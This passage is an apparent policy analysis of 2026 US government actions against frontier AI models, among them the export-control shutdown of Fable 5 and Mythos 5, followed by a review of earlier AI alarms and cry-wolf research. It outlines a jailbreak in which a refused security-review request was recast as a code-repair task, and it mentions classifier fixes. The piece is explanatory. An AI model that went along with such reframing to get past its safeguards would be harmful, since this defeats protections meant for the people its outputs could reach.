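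A pause might gain little time, since two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third could. But a foreign government can also steal an attack, and each new result inside an AI company gives it more to steal. Goldwasser's argument is strong against a complete stop but weaker against the reported request for small teams, because small teams could still find weaknesses and warn defenders while fewer people had access to the details.

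### Acting before there are rules

Officials acted on very different evidence in these cases, and the public could check only part of it.

| Step in 2026 | Evidence behind it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bank meeting, April | Anthropic's word, added to banks' older fears | A few published examples |
| Executive order, June | None cited in the order, though UK AISI had published tests | UK AISI's results |
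| GPT-5.6 request, June | OpenAI's briefings and a comparison with Mythos Preview | OpenAI's summary of its own tests |
| GPT-5.6 approval, July | CAISI's tests and talks with OpenAI | That testing had taken place |
| Cryptography request, reported in December | Secret findings and fears of theft | Officials' statements that a discovery was valid |

Critics complain that this amounts to licensing without a law. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the informal system had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Companies have no published criteria to cite and no clear way to appeal an unfavourable decision, so officials could favour one developer over another.

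The events of June partly support this complaint. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 22, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos but met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Three days later, news broke that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because it was like Mythos. OpenAI had built GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work, which may explain the difference in treatment, but without published criteria nobody could tell whether officials were applying one standard or several.

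It is also doubtful that the GPT-5.6 request was fully voluntary. The order of 2 June let developers choose whether to take part in a review, but by the time officials approached OpenAI, they had already forced its main competitor to take two models offline. A company in that position might reasonably expect an order if it refused.

The best argument for stepping in early is that a model can be ready before the rules are. GPT-5.6 was ready five weeks before the agencies' deadline for a framework, so a government that waited for rules would have allowed the model's release without completing its tests. The public launch was delayed by only 13 days, until officials had finished. A delay that short needs much less evidence to justify it than an open-ended restriction would.

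Speed does not explain the secrecy, however. Officials could have made the same request in June and published a short letter stating which ability worried them, when the request would lapse and who would hear an appeal. None of this would have given attackers useful information. The cryptography request is a harder case because even saying which codes are weak could help an attacker. But a court or a congressional committee could still review the evidence in private.

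By September the government had a testing framework, so it could no longer use the excuse that there had been no time to write rules, but it kept the framework confidential. The December Axios article reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, outsiders can't check whether those models were dangerous, or whether similar ones from other companies got through.

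## How did one company's report take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. The Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using either model, and by the night of 12 June Anthropic had cut off every customer from both. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

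Officials had reason to know before the launch that the safeguards weren't perfect. Anthropic had said that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. CNAS notes that the company's report on Fable 5 described a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed within hours and extended to longer tasks within days. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official later complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company had told Axios only that officials knew about the launch and did not object.

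### Jassy's call

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who had led the administration's response to the first Mythos model. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

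Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the administration had asked the company for feedback. This and the earlier account could both be true if officials had requested the tests and the call merely gave Jassy a chance to mention the result. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security. The Financial Times gave a third version, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, in which Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised general concerns about frontier models without focusing particularly on Anthropic.

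How much the result proved depends partly on whether the government asked for the tests. In a hypothetical case where officials asked six companies to attack Fable 5, and each had a 30% chance of finding a minor bypass even in a well-defended model, there would be an 88% chance that at least one found something if they worked separately. A single report would then be weak evidence about how well Anthropic had protected the model. At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but the published accounts don't establish whether they had found jailbreaks of their own or had heard about Amazon's.

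### Friday 12 June

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a government licence for any foreign national to use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

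The government intended the shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction. When Dario Amodei called Lutnick to say that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. That night Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 every minute, and the answers stopped at 9:59 p.m.

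| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who gave this account |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and cyber director Sean Cairncross discuss Fable 5 | Officials, to Politico |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Amodei | Person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | Anthropic source, to Axios |
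| Afternoon | Amodei joins three calls with senior officials | Officials, to Politico |
| 5:21 p.m. | The order arrives | Anthropic |
| Evening | Lutnick tells Amodei that the aim is to take the models offline | US official, to Axios |
| 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison |

A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had neither begged nor asked, and had only set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat. The reported times are consistent with parts of both accounts. A deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the order arrived. But an official told Axios that the talks took place early on Friday, which conflicts with Anthropic's account of a first call at 1 p.m.

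Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. But Amodei evidently had a good idea of what the officials meant. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on the calls he argued that the technique was narrow and far less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards.

David Sacks wrote the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks was relaying what he had heard from people inside and outside government. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Producing a fix that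 satisfied the government then took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could have met the request that afternoon only by withdrawing the model, which it chose not to do.

### The suspicion about China

The day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one unnamed source, the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan then wrote that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, which Albergotti had not claimed. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

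The suspicion may have come from a dispute a few weeks earlier, when the administration threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that this was a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic withdrew its access without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company was South Korean. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

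None of this is evidence that anyone in China used Amazon's technique. But the earlier dispute had damaged trust, and the Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have given some officials an opportunity to do what they already wanted.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, gave the first detailed public description of the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the report. She explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts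 for testing the repairs.

Moussouris argued that defenders need this help every day, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic had given her the report, so the company had chosen its own reviewer, but she also served on a Commerce Department advisory committee and had helped negotiate international export controls on hacking software.

Anthropic's later review supported her reading. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All the other models it tested, at least eight, could also reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and CAISI's praise for the safeguards, which Anthropic reported, doesn't confirm the results.

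Fable 5 had refused some of this harmless work because Anthropic had deliberately set the model's filters to block requests that were probably innocent, which the company calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can unlock these mostly harmless tasks without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had unlocked only tasks within the safety margin.

More than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and the number later passed 100. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort. The signers argued that other models could do the same things and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Stamos added that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete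 attack without human help.

The signatories knew from daily use what other models could do, but according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticized some signatories for playing down Mythos's hacking abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat.

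### The models return

Herrera and Nolan report that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA judged those changes inadequate. That judgment is consistent with CAISI's high opinion of the safeguards, because strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness.

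Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but officials credited the technical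 changes.

### Why officials believed it and acted so quickly

Amazon was persuasive because officials could assume that it knew the product and did not want it banned. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. Jassy could also reach a cabinet member within hours, so his warning bypassed staff who might have asked whether other models could do the same thing. Zvi suspects that the White House misunderstood the finding because one non-specialist had described it to another.

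Anthropic's own warnings made the report more alarming. According to Politico, officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he wouldn't withdraw a model with a known security hole. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and thought it was serious, almost by definition, if outsiders had a way to use such a weapon.

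This reasoning is sound if the jailbreak was serious enough. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak that removed them would have given the public capabilities that Anthropic had said the public shouldn't have. Anthropic replied that every model has narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling a product over one would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. But it had launched Fable 5 without first agreeing with officials how severe a jailbreak would have to be to justify a recall, so the two sides had no shared scale for judging whether this one was minor.

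An official also told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A developer could conclude that saying less about its models is safer. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order might discourage laboratories from being open with the government.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later denied that the order was based on a phone call and told a House committee that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Published accounts clearly place only the NSA's check before the order. A White House official told Politico that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the agency and felt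 it had "proof". The agency may well have confirmed that the technique worked, but this wouldn't show that Fable 5 had revealed anything other models couldn't.

Kessler's bureau had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so Commerce could act within a day. Officials had asked for a fix on Friday, but the export licence rule controlled only who could use the models, so they could not order a fix alone. CNAS recommends a wider range of responses, from fixing the jailbreak or limiting access to users with verified identities to a full shutdown.

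The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer safeguards by design. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to cut off these users, many of whom were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software. Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one, according to reports that Zvi collected.

Export law was also a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users only send questions and receive answers, and never see the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training).

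Commerce could reply that a rival can partly copy a model by collecting a huge number of its answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the same rules exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

### What a test on the first day could have settled

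The quickest useful check was to give Amazon's requests to a few older models. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had found the same abilities in other public models, including GPT-5.5, but officials had little reason to trust its claim. CAISI or the NSA could have repeated the comparison in hours. If they had got the same result, they would have known that the report itself contained nothing unusually dangerous.

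That comparison would still have left a reasonable worry. If the technique could get Fable 5 to do one forbidden thing, it might get the model to do something much worse. To find out, Zvi proposed that testers choose real software flaws that Mythos could exploit and weaker models couldn't, and then try to exploit them with Fable 5 and Amazon's technique. Other people could try the same task with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

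A small trial could have given a clear answer. If, to use invented figures again, Mythos 5 succeeded in half of its attempts on the chosen flaws, a Fable 5 fully unlocked by Amazon's technique would have about a one-in-a-million chance of failing 20 separate attempts in a row. Twenty failures would therefore have shown that this technique didn't unlock Mythos's abilities, though a different jailbreak still might have. A first result by Saturday morning was realistic, because Anthropic already had suitable material from its Firefox experiment in April and its first Mythos model had produced a working attack overnight.

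Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 down for a day to allow for the test while still disputing the finding. Zvi thought the jailbreak claim was nonsense but believed the company should have complied for political reasons. A day offline would have hurt the company far less than the nearly three weeks it lost, though agreeing would have made the next such demand harder to refuse.

A reassuring result would probably have persuaded officials who mainly feared that the public could now use Mythos. It would have been less likely to persuade the NSA officials who had wanted export controls before Amazon tested anything.

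## Which alarms about AI proved overstated?

Nobody ran the test that would have shown whether the alarm over Fable 5 was justified. But enough has happened since several older alarms about AI to try to judge them.

Hindsight makes it easy to choose whichever version of a warning suits the verdict, so it helps to put the same questions to every alarm:

1. What exactly did the warner claim?
2. By when was the harm supposed to come?
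3. What evidence did the warner have?
4. What did people do in response?
5. What happened?
6. Could precautions explain why the harm stayed away?

An alarm was overstated if the predicted harm didn't occur by the predicted date, or was much smaller than claimed, and precautions can't explain the difference. If precautions might explain it, the date hasn't passed, or nobody has checked properly, the alarm is "unsettled". A warning without a date can stay unsettled forever, which is a fault in the warning.

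The hardest part of judging whether an alarm was overstated is accounting for precautions, which may have prevented the harm. The best check is to see whether the harm occurred at a time or place without them. A finding that an alarm was overstated applies only to the claim, not to the decision to act on it.

### GPT-2 and its slogan

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company limited the release because it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

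In its announcement, OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and it promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It gave no probability of harm and no date. Many people remember a stronger statement. In April 2026, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had declared the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement.

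In February, the alarm about GPT-2 was based on the quality of its writing. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. The model was new, and OpenAI had no examples of anyone misusing it.

Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its writer did not claim to know the right answer. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought that withholding such an easily copied model achieved little but might set a useful precedent.

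OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a larger version in May, a larger one still in August and the full model in November, and looked for misuse during those nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched online forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was carrying them out. The people involved knew little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought media coverage of the launch had prompted it. If so, the alarm about GPT-2 had itself attracted some of the interest in misusing it.

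This search could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Tests of GPT-2 itself gave more support to the original worry. Researchers at Cornell University had it continue a real New York Times story, picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts and asked people whether the results were credible. About 66% found the articles from the May version credible. For the two largest versions the figure was about 75%, close to that for real Times articles. Because the researchers selected the articles, this measures what a person could achieve with GPT-2's help rather than what it would produce unattended. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy, but the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector had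 fallen to 76% when someone trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, as a spammer might.

GPT-2 could help people write convincing fakes, but hardly anyone seems to have used it for that. OpenAI's precautions explain little of this. In August 2019 a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show how feasible it was to build one, and in November OpenAI released the original. Anyone could download these models, yet no wave of GPT-2 fakes followed.

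The slogan was badly overstated. OpenAI's own statement was only mildly overstated, because the company described possible misuse and admitted doubt. The concern was also more justified for the technology in general than for this model. In May 2024 OpenAI reported closing accounts that five covert influence operations had used to write posts and articles with far better models, though it found that the operations had gained little extra audience.

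### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had sent the company's board a letter. The board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive days earlier, and he was now returning to the job. Two unnamed sources said the letter warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. They connected it with a project called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren, and said the letter was one of several reasons for Altman's dismissal.

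Reuters had not seen the letter, and the people who wrote it did not respond to questions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and a letter in a message to staff. But a person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm's review, which found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The review makes it unlikely that Q* caused the dismissal, but doesn't settle whether anybody sent a letter.

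The claim about Q* is hard to judge because nobody outside OpenAI has read the letter that made it. The summary "could threaten humanity" fits either a warning that Q* was already dangerous, which would have been wrong, or a warning that the method might lead to dangerous systems within a few years, which would have been much more reasonable.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* was now called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, which came out of that work. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem at length before answering. It rated the model's overall risk "medium" on its own scale, which permitted release. Millions of people used o1 without any disaster.

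Solving school-level mathematics was weak evidence of a threat to humanity, but better evidence of a training method that would improve. Other developers adopted similar training, and the strongest models of 2026, including those that broke into Hugging Face, depend on it. The researchers may therefore have recognized an important development early. The popular story that OpenAI already had a system that endangered humanity in 2023 was overstated. Whether the letter itself was overstated will remain unsettled unless somebody publishes it.

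### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI fakes to disrupt them. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he was especially concerned about models' ability to manipulate voters, with an election due the next year. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in late 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

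These warnings mixed two claims. One was that fakes would flood the campaigns, which researchers could check by counting the fakes. The other, much stronger claim was that fakes would change who won. Few experts said this outright, but headlines often implied it.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral AI fakes during the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but the institute's independent counts were also low.

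Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine Wired had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, which included satire and campaign material that used a synthetic version of the candidate's own voice. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator, so AI added little to what was already possible.

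Nobody can measure directly how many votes the fakes changed. Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes in total, and he would have lost the presidency if he had lost all three. To decide the US election, fakes would therefore have needed to move about 115,000 voters from Kamala Harris to Trump, in the right proportions across the three states, which isn't an absurdly large number. The Turing Institute's researchers found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result, but cautioned that the data on voters' behaviour were too thin to rule one out.

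Romania is the hardest case for sceptics. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024. The court mentioned AI, but the published evidence mostly concerned undeclared funding and coordinated accounts that promoted one candidate on TikTok.

Precautions probably helped a little. In January 2024 a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. US regulators soon confirmed that robocalls with AI voices were illegal without consent, and later fined the consultant $6 million. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the election. But determined forgers could still download image and voice generators without such restrictions.

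The claim that fakes would swing the 2024 elections was therefore overstated, as was the milder claim that there would be a flood of them. In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued that such fears were overstated because misinformation was already plentiful and cheap to produce, and its reach is limited by how many people want to read it. Their explanation fits what happened, though it may not hold for elections in which chatbots argue with voters one at a time.

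### Biological weapons

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts and found that the AI models of the time could supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply the rest. He warned that this would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

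The date Amodei forecast, between July 2025 and July 2026, has passed, and no large biological attack that relied on AI is publicly known. But he forecast an ability, not an attack, and such attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of an attack was 2% without AI's help and 4% with it. A year without an attack would then be 98% likely in the first case and 96% likely in the second, so it would barely help distinguish the two cases.

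In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no experience of such work, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

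The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus harmless to people. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The people assessing the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

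Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with parts of the work. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

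Because so few participants succeeded, the main result is much weaker evidence than the headline "no difference" suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A reader who initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference should still put the chance of a doubling at roughly 30% after seeing four successes in one group and five in the other. A repeat would need about four times as many participants to detect a doubling reliably.

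Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect on novices, but it does not rule out a modest one.

The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The trial ended in August 2025, near the start of the period Amodei had named. It tested novices. Someone with training might make better use of a model's advice and notice its mistakes. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests.

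Opus 4 had looked more alarming in a test of written plans. Before the model's release in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Partly for this reason, the company could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT agent in July. The trial suggests that novices can do less in the lab than a good written plan would indicate, which is a reason to give such tests less weight but not to ignore them.

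It is still unclear whether Amodei's forecast was overstated. The companies' findings don't confirm it, because neither company had established that its model could enable an attack. The lack of an attack doesn't refute it either, because the forecast applied only if safeguards were missing, and both companies added some. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that even Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, though only under its own narrow interpretation. A larger trial with 2026 models, including people with some laboratory training, would do more to settle the question than further years without an attack.

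### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Four AI alarms are too few to show how often warnings about new technology turn out to be false. Health and environmental regulation has a longer record. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons from early warnings", Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, and confirmed that the regulation was needless in only four of them.

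To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have imposed measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. The four that qualified were all American:

- The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as the year before.
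- A mass vaccination campaign in 1976 prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- Regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, because it caused bladder cancer in rats.
- Regulators were slow to approve irradiation, which kills germs in food, despite evidence that it was safe for consumers.

Of the other 84 alarms, the chapter lists 28 as real risks and 32 as still uncertain. In 11 more, including the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, governments had never regulated, so even a baseless alarm could not count as false regulation. In the remaining 13, critics had looked at only part of the risk, or the dispute was about harm from the remedy.

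The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. It is 4 out of all 88 cases, or about 5%, and 4 out of the 32 cases with a clear answer, or 13%. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also counted as false, which is too harsh for some of them, it would be 15 out of 43, or 35%.

Another problem is that Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few books by critics of regulation, so their list is a sample of alarms that those critics disliked. Readers can use it to show that the critics were often wrong, but not to estimate what share of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner also required strict proof only for calling an alarm false, so a risk that scientists still disputed never counted as a false alarm. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers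 is stronger than this sample can support.

By that definition, the GPT-2 delay would not count as a false alarm, because a company chose it and no government required it. The order against Fable 5 would count if later evidence showed with high confidence that the jailbreak had not posed the risk officials suspected.

The swine flu alarm is the most instructive of the four for AI, because officials had good reasons to worry but handled the uncertainty badly. In early 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts believed no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One expert adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed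 this. Two studies, one of volunteers and one of monkeys, then suggested the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead.

Officials stopped the campaign over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Storing the vaccine would have delayed vaccination somewhat if the epidemic had come, since distribution was slow, but because no epidemic came, it would have spared people the side effects. Developers and governments can take similar intermediate steps, such as preparing safeguards or restricting a release while testers find out whether a model is as dangerous as it looks.

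### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

An overstated warning might do lasting damage if it leads people to ignore the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone can see what happens afterward. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Longer advance notice saved lives, but this effect was about the same size. Forecasters who issued more warnings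 to miss fewer tornadoes would therefore lose about as much through false alarms as they gained.

This study measured deaths, the most important outcome, but not whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the statistics did not capture. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States what they had done after tornado alerts. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken shelter or other precautions. People's guesses about the ratio were also unrelated to the real figure, which may explain this result. But the answers relied on memory, and an earlier national survey had found that the real ratio did predict behaviour.

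Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms and hold everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. The researchers made a computer's advice more cautious for some students than for others, so its false-alarm ratio ranged from 53% to 68%.

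In a controlled weather experiment, the most cautious advice led to the worst decisions, with an average expected cost of $1,056 a night, compared with $1,012 for the best group and $920 for perfect decisions. The least cautious advice did slightly worse than the best, perhaps because it missed too many freezes. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers considered the result for the most cautious advice the first significant cry-wolf effect in such an experiment, though a moderate one.

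Giving the probability of a freeze alongside the advice helped more than making the advice less cautious. It cut the average cost from $1,052 to $1,002 and made students more likely to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment published in Management Science, similarly found that flat recommendations to act were less effective than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

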